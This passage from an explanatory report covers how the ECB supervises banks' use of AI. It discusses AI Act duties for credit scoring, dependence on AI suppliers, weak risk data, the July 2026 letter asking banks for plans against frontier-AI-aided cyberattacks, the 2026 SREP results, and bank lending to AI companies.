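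For high-risk systems, the Act sets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The "provider", which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, has the heaviest duties. A "deployer", which only uses the system, has lighter duties. Nine of the workshop banks had built their credit-scoring systems in-house. If those systems count as AI under the Act and score individuals, the banks will generally be both provider and deployer. A bank must also assess how its credit scoring could affect people's fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant can ask what role the AI had in the decision.

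The ECB does not enforce these duties. For banks' high-risk systems, the Act normally makes the national authorities that supervise financial firms responsible for enforcement, and requires them to pass on to the ECB anything relevant to its work. To avoid duplication, the Act also treats banks' compliance with financial governance rules as meeting some of its requirements. Montagner called that existing supervision a strong foundation for implementing the Act. The ECB contributes to a group on AI in financial services under the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states. The EBA is legally required to monitor financial innovation and seek a coordinated approach to supervising it, as its *Special topic* describes.

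The AI Act protects the applicant, while banking supervision protects the bank's soundness. If a model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one district, those people are harmed, but the bank loses only some profitable business. Accepting too many borrowers who will default is a larger problem for the bank. Machado said that bias becomes a concern for banking supervisors when it leads a bank to systematically underestimate or misprice risk. Applicants who are wrongly rejected because of bias therefore rely mainly on the AI Act and consumer law for protection.

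The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties that cover credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay the day after Buch presented the priorities, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. The delay gave banks 16 more months to prepare their credit scoring, but it did not change what supervisors could already ask about the same models under banking law. Other parts of the Act took effect earlier, with bans on certain uses of AI starting in February 2025 and duties for the makers of general-purpose models in August 2025.

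Most of the generative AI that Machado described falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. A tool that reviews contracts or writes code does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. DORA and the general governance rules matter more than the Act for these uses, so the ECB cannot leave generative AI to the authorities that enforce the Act.

### Efficiency, competition and the cost of investment

Montagner opened his speech of 3 February by suggesting that the greatest risk to European banks might be "the innovations they fail to pursue". He thought that the licences, branches and existing customers that had long made banks feel safe were protecting them less and less from new competitors. These included financial technology companies and digital-only banks, which can build their services without old IT systems, and large technology companies with customers around the world. Banks that failed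 to modernise could lose revenue and become more vulnerable to shocks, and their old systems might also leave them more exposed to cyberattacks.

So far, banks seem to use AI mainly to make existing processes more efficient, which is also the easiest kind of benefit to overstate. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) summarises a discussion that found most projects had this aim and did not bring new business models or new ways to price credit. That finding apparently concerned British firms in particular.

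Suppose a bank buys AI assistants for 5,000 employees at €30 a month each, or €1.8 million a year. If every employee saves one hour a week for 44 weeks, and an hour of work costs €50, the saved time is valued at €11 million a year. But the bank is spending €1.8 million more. The saved time reduces expenses only if the bank employs fewer people, spends less on contractors or avoids hiring, and it raises revenue only if staff use it to win or keep business.

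The ECB's evidence on the returns from digital investment is ambiguous. Montagner reported an internal analysis that found banks' digital investment correlated with both higher costs and higher profitability. Banks may spend first and earn more later as a result, or profitable banks may simply have more money for technology. A weak bank therefore cannot conclude from this correlation that spending more on AI will make it profitable.

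Machado saw an unclear strategy or a poor analysis of costs and benefits as a warning sign, but not ambition itself. He expected fragmented governance, badly allocated capital and unnoticed risks if a bank starts many AI projects without a common plan. On job cuts, ECB Watch noted that Machado had stressed that AI would not replace the ECB's own staff, while the ECB encouraged banks to use digitalisation to cut costs.

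### Dependence on a few suppliers

Montagner warned that banks often get generative AI from a handful of major providers outside the EU. This can add to their existing dependence on a few technology suppliers, many of them also non-European. A bank may buy a document tool from a small European company that uses a large American developer's model, which runs on a third company's cloud. Another bank may buy from a different software company and still depend on the same model and cloud.

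A technical failure at an AI supplier could interrupt services at many banks at once. A supplier could also raise its prices or change its model, and a bank that had built its processes around that supplier would find it expensive to leave. Political conflict could cut off access to a working service. Lagarde also warned that firms relying on similar models might react to events in the same way.

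DORA gives supervisors some ways to address this. Banks must analyse the risks before signing new technology contracts and keep track of subcontractors that support critical functions. Direct EU oversight of the most critical suppliers was due to begin in January 2026, though the ECB stressed that this does not relieve banks of their own duties. The ECB also planned to examine in depth how selected banks would cope with a major cloud failure. Machado advised banks to rely less on technology that only one cloud provider offers and to maintain tested alternatives for critical services.

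Such measures work better against the failure of one supplier than against dependence on a group of them. A bank that can switch between two American models is protected against an outage or a price rise at either company, but not against a political decision that affects both. If European alternatives are not good enough for the task, the bank can only limit its reliance on AI or keep a slower process ready, and both reduce the savings that justified the project. Machado linked technology choices to Europe's "digital sovereignty", but a bank supervisor has little power over which companies develop the best models.

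### Why weak risk data limits AI

In the 2026–28 priorities, the ECB presented strong risk data aggregation and risk reporting as another condition for benefiting from AI and advanced analytics. Many banks are far from meeting this condition, and the ECB called progress slow. Inspections between 2022 and 2024 and targeted reviews in 2024 found weaknesses in banks' data governance, IT architecture and data accuracy.

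Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) explains, in a contribution on the Czech market, that financial firms have long histories of customers and transactions, but these often sit in old systems and separate databases, and departments describe them differently. The remedy begins with making someone responsible for each important dataset, measuring its quality, controlling access and stating what people may use it for.

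Suppose a manager asks an internal AI assistant how much the bank has lent to a large construction group. One database lists the parent company, another lists two subsidiaries under old names, and a third contains guarantees. If the assistant finds only the parent company's record, it may give a fluent answer that is far too low. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but might know from experience that the subsidiaries exist. A better language model will not reliably solve this if nobody has recorded that the companies belong to the same group.

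The ECB argued for this link but published no comparison showing that banks with better risk data earn more from AI. Its argument is strongest for the uses closest to a bank's main risks, such as credit scoring and answering questions about exposures, because these need accurate data on the bank's loans. It is weaker for coding assistants, which do not need that data.

The ECB can enforce its expectations on risk data much more firmly than those on AI. Risk data remained one of the five vulnerabilities in the 2026–28 priorities, and the ECB has a published guide, carries out inspections and follows a defined process for escalating measures against banks that do not improve. In December 2024 the Supervisory Board approved a strategy covering all supervised banks, which began with bank boards' responsibility for risk data and later extended to data quality and IT architecture. During 2026,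 a bank that ran AI on poor risk data was therefore more likely to face formal measures over the data than over the AI.

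## Frontier AI, cyber risk and the 2027–29 priorities

Until mid-2026 the ECB mostly focused on banks' own use of AI, and it was still learning how they used generative AI. On 7 July, Claudia Buch asked the chief executives of all significant institutions for plans to deal with cyberattacks aided by frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The plans were due by 31 October 2026.

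### Why banks have less time

Some mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read data or take control of a system. An exploit is a working method of attacking a vulnerability. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it issues a correction, or patch, which every user then has to install. Attackers try to finish an exploit before users install the patch.

Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, argued that new AI models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits at "unprecedented speed". If criminals need 30 days after a patch is released to write an exploit, a bank that takes 20 days to install the patch has ten days to spare. If they need only two days, the same bank is exposed for 18 days.

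Software makers can also use the same models to search their own products for flaws, and Buch told banks to prepare for more frequent patches in larger volumes. A bank that receives 150 patches a month but can install only 100 would have a backlog of 300 after six months.

Buch thought that AI made existing risks materialise faster and on a larger scale, rather than creating entirely new ones. She saw this as a lasting change that did not depend on any single tool. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed European governments, and Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) describes it as particularly good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Buch named no model in the letter, which was sensible because the European Commission expects such capabilities to become more widely accessible, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit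 AI defence plans* (2026).

She also gave no figures on AI-aided attacks against banks, so her argument is based on what the models can do, not on losses banks have suffered. That is a reasonable basis for action because replacing an old banking system can take years, and if supervisors waited for losses, banks would start too late.

### The letter of 7 July

Euronews reported that 110 banks received the letter. In *ECB tells banks*, Pape (2026) wrote that they included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and saw the request as a preview of what US regulators might eventually demand. International banks often share IT systems across countries, so some of these units may depend on their parent companies to carry out their plans.

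On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning, dated 25 June, about frontier AI. The ECB's president chairs the ESRB, which monitors risks to the whole EU financial system. The ESRB considered frontier AI models a source of systemic risk in the short to medium term. Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* reports the ESRB's view that response times had fallen from days to minutes.

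The ECB wanted each action plan to build on the bank's existing cyber-risk strategy and to set out concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and a timetable. It named six areas.

| Area | Time frame | Examples of actions the ECB suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Short term | List IT assets, including open-source components and software from suppliers; reduce and monitor those connected to the internet |
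| Patching | Short term | Scan for vulnerabilities in order of priority; have enough staff for more patches; allow emergency changes |
| Monitoring | Short term | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in |
| Governance and suppliers | Short term | Check budgets and staffing; train employees; find out whether suppliers can patch faster |
| Layered defence | Longer term | Divide networks into separate parts; keep verifying users and devices; replace outdated systems |
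| Response and recovery | Longer term | Test backups and crisis plans; practise severe attacks; exchange information with other banks |

The plans had to cover these areas, but banks could choose among the individual actions. Buch set no time limit for installing a patch and no minimum budget. This flexibility lets a bank fit its plan to its own systems, which is useful when one bank runs mostly in the cloud and another on decades-old mainframes. It also makes the plans harder to compare, and a bank could write a long plan without committing to a measurable improvement.

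### One vulnerability, step by step

Suppose a bank's website uses an open-source component to read documents that customers upload. The component's developers find a serious vulnerability and release a patch. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong, and an AI model can do this quickly.

The bank first has to know that it uses the component. If its list of IT assets is incomplete, it may patch the component on its website but miss a second copy inside a program bought from a supplier. The ECB therefore put identifying assets, including other companies' software, at the start of the short-term work.

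The bank must then decide how soon to install the patch. A bank that changes its systems only once a month could leave the website exposed for weeks. But a patch installed without proper testing may stop the website from working or interrupt payments, which harms customers even without an attack. Buch asked for procedures that permit rapid changes "while maintaining operational stability". In practice the bank will have to decide in advance which systems justify the greater risk of a hurried change. An internet-facing website is a much stronger candidate than an internal archive.

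The bank has to wait for its supplier to repair the second copy. The ECB said contracts and service agreements should reflect the need for faster repairs, and stressed that banks remain fully accountable for risks from IT services they outsource. If the contract gives the supplier 30 days to make a repair, the bank's own speed makes little difference. Renegotiating may be hard for a smaller bank, since a large software company has many other customers.

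If the ESRB is right that banks could have only minutes to respond, faster patching will not be enough, because no bank can test and install a patch across all its systems that quickly. Attackers can also exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, for which no patch exists yet. The longer-term part of the letter therefore assumes that attackers will get past the outer defences. If the bank has separated the document reader from its customer database and given it only the access it needs, an intruder who takes over the reader still cannot reach the accounts. If these controls fail, tested backups limit the damage.

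Accurate inventories, restricted access and tested backups were good practice long before frontier AI, and DORA, on which Buch based her request, already obliges banks to manage IT risk. Buch added urgency by telling boards that they might have to revisit their IT investment, staffing and tolerance for IT risk. Many boards will need help with this, since few non-executive directors have IT expertise.

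### Old findings and banks' own AI

Buch asked banks to address open findings on IT security "without delay", including those from inspections, targeted reviews and the 2024 cyber stress test. This may be the most effective demand in the letter, because supervisors have already identified these weaknesses and asked the banks to correct them, whereas banks choose the commitments in their action plans. If a bank does nothing, the ECB has an established process for escalating from a measure to a binding decision and a penalty.

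In the letter, the ECB also encouraged banks to consider using AI tools to find vulnerabilities and detect attacks, provided they first assessed the benefits and risks and kept humans in charge of oversight. A defensive tool must react quickly to be useful, but the more it can do without approval, the more harm it can cause by mistake. A tool that can disconnect a payment system needs much tighter limits than one that flags a suspicious login, which is easy to supervise. The ECB left it to banks to set those limits.

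Banks were also to review their risk appetite to reflect both their internal use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. Buch suggested that they consider their "origination policies", which govern how they grant new loans, probably because a cyberattack can also ruin a borrower. A manufacturer whose factories are shut down for two months may miss its repayments, even if the bank's own systems are secure.

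### What the ECB postponed

The specialists who repair a bank's systems often also answer supervisors' questions about them. To free some of their time, the ECB moved the deadline for its yearly IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It would consider case by case whether to change inspections, deep dives and the follow-up of less relevant recommendations.

In *Frontier AI*, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, had asked the ECB to go further by cancelling the 2026 questionnaire altogether and delaying relevant on-site inspections. It also wanted the "threat-led" penetration tests under DORA delayed. AFME argued that these exercises compete directly for specialists' time and that a delay would have limited effect on regulators' aims.

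The argument is good for the questionnaire, which collects what a bank reports about itself, but much weaker for penetration tests, which show whether intruders can get in. A bank that postpones its test has more staff to fix known problems but will learn later about unknown ones, which an attacker with a frontier model is likely to find. The ECB's case-by-case approach allows for this difference, although it leaves a bank uncertain about its workload until it has spoken to its JST.

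### Access to the best models

AI can help defenders as much as attackers, but only if defenders can use it. According to Linklaters' summary, the ESRB's warning described three imbalances. The leading AI providers are outside the EU, which makes the EU dependent on them and exposes it to geopolitical risk. Frontier models lower attackers' costs and raise defenders' costs. Financial firms also have very different resources, so the weakest could endanger the others.

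The third point limits what the ECB can achieve alone. The ECB wrote to the largest banks, which can generally afford security teams. A small bank or payment company connected to the same systems may not have a security team, and other authorities supervise it. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, agreed with the ESRB's warning and urged firms to adapt their defences. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that they were also working with national authorities to clarify supervisors' expectations and communicate them consistently to firms. They considered DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation and were in contact with the technology suppliers designated as critical under DORA.

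To address the first imbalance, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, planned to produce a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 explaining how AI providers can give organisations in the EU access to advanced models for cyber defence. Such guidance could spare each bank from negotiating alone, but it cannot by itself oblige an American company to grant access. If defenders elsewhere get a powerful model months before European banks do, those banks will depend even more on patches that others write.

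### The plans and the 2026 SREP results

On 9 November, nine days after the deadline, the ECB told euro area finance ministers in its written overview that it was assessing the plans for areas to improve and intended to share good practices with the industry. Each JST discusses its own bank's plan and monitors progress, while a horizontal analysis compares all the plans. This comparison could reveal problems that no single bank sees. For example, if 60 banks rely on the same supplier to patch the same product within a day, the supplier may not manage it for all of them.

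The results of the 2026 SREP followed on 19 November. The assessment covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor supervisory scores at nearly three-quarters. If both figures concern cyber and IT risk and refer to all 108 banks, about 99 banks had deficiencies and roughly 80 had poor scores.

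The 92% figure is less informative than it looks, because a deficiency can be anything from an incomplete list of software to a backup that does not work, and supervisors find something to correct at almost every bank. The scores are more worrying because they reflect a judgement about the bank's risk, not just the presence of a fault. However, "poor" is Walker's word and presumably means the worse half of the ECB's four-point scale. Operational and IT risk also had the worst average scores in 2025, so the weakness predates the alarm about frontier AI.

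Neither figure measures how well a bank would withstand an AI-aided attack. The results came out less than three weeks after the plans were due, so the plans can hardly have improved them. The results are better read as a description of the starting point, which suggests that most banks started with earlier work unfinished.

### The priorities for 2027–29

When the ECB published its 2027–29 priorities with the SREP results, it said that it was keeping capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and focusing its priorities on banks' "financial and operational resilience" (ECB, 2026). These themes resemble the two priorities of the ECB's 2026–28 cycle. Geopolitics also remained prominent. According to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026), the ECB warned that the effects of geopolitical shocks would take time to appear in banks, and called for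 prudence.

AI now affects operational resilience through both the systems banks use and the tools attackers use against them. The ECB set out its position on both in the overview of 9 November. It saw digitalisation and AI as ways for banks to become more efficient, serve customers better and compete, and said that they require sound strategic planning. It also warned that new technologies can increase risks and make banks more dependent on suppliers. It had said much the same about banks' own AI a year earlier. The July letter set a deadline and required a document, but it did not require an inventory of a bank's AI use cases or a policy on AI in lending.

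Some of the work for 2027 follows from that letter. Banks must complete the postponed questionnaire by February. JSTs will monitor the action plans, and the ECB will share the conclusions of its comparison and may hold workshops, depending on the results and on how frontier AI develops. Buch also promised a separate letter on quantum computers, which could eventually break the encryption that banks commonly use. She wrote that the move to "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand them, may take longer but "must start now". Many banks will therefore run a second large IT programme alongside the first, using some of the same specialists.

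Digital transformation also covers more than AI. Around a third of the banks the ECB directly supervises are involved in crypto-assets, and some are exploring tokenising deposits, or recording them as digital units that can move between parties on a shared ledger. In September 2026 the euro area's central banks launched Pontes, a service that lets financial firms settle such transactions in central bank money. These projects also need secure software and reliable suppliers, so they add to the systems a bank has to protect.

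### Lending to the AI industry

AI could also test banks' financial resilience, because some of them lend to the companies that build it. Using loan records for the second quarter of 2026, the ECB estimates this lending at €62 billion. Even if banks lost a quarter of it, the €15.5 billion loss would equal 0.3% of their committed corporate exposures. That would hurt a bank with many such loans but be manageable for the banking system.

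The figure is less precise than it appears. The ECB identified borrowers by industry, counting data centres, semiconductor companies and software developers. A company that writes payroll software may therefore count as AI-related, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also omits indirect lending and some data centres, which would make it too low.

Indirect lending is harder to trace. A bank may lend to a private credit fund, an investment fund that makes loans to companies, and the fund may lend to the builder of a data centre, but the bank's records show a loan to a fund. If the data centre finds no tenants, the builder may default, and the fund may struggle to repay the bank. The ECB said that euro area financial institutions have relatively small exposures to private credit, concentrated in the largest institutions, but that problems in private credit could still affect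 banks.

The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) gives reasons to expect this risk to grow. AI companies were taking on more debt, and their share prices depended on very ambitious expectations of future earnings. "Circular financing" also made it hard to judge the real demand for their products. For instance, when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, both can report growth before any outside customer has paid.

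The ECB devoted two of the review's three special features to AI, one on its adoption in finance and the wider economy and the other on its connection with cyber risk. In the foreword, it named rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers as risks to firms and public authorities. A bank could both lend to a company and depend on its cloud service, but the €62 billion estimate measures only the lending.
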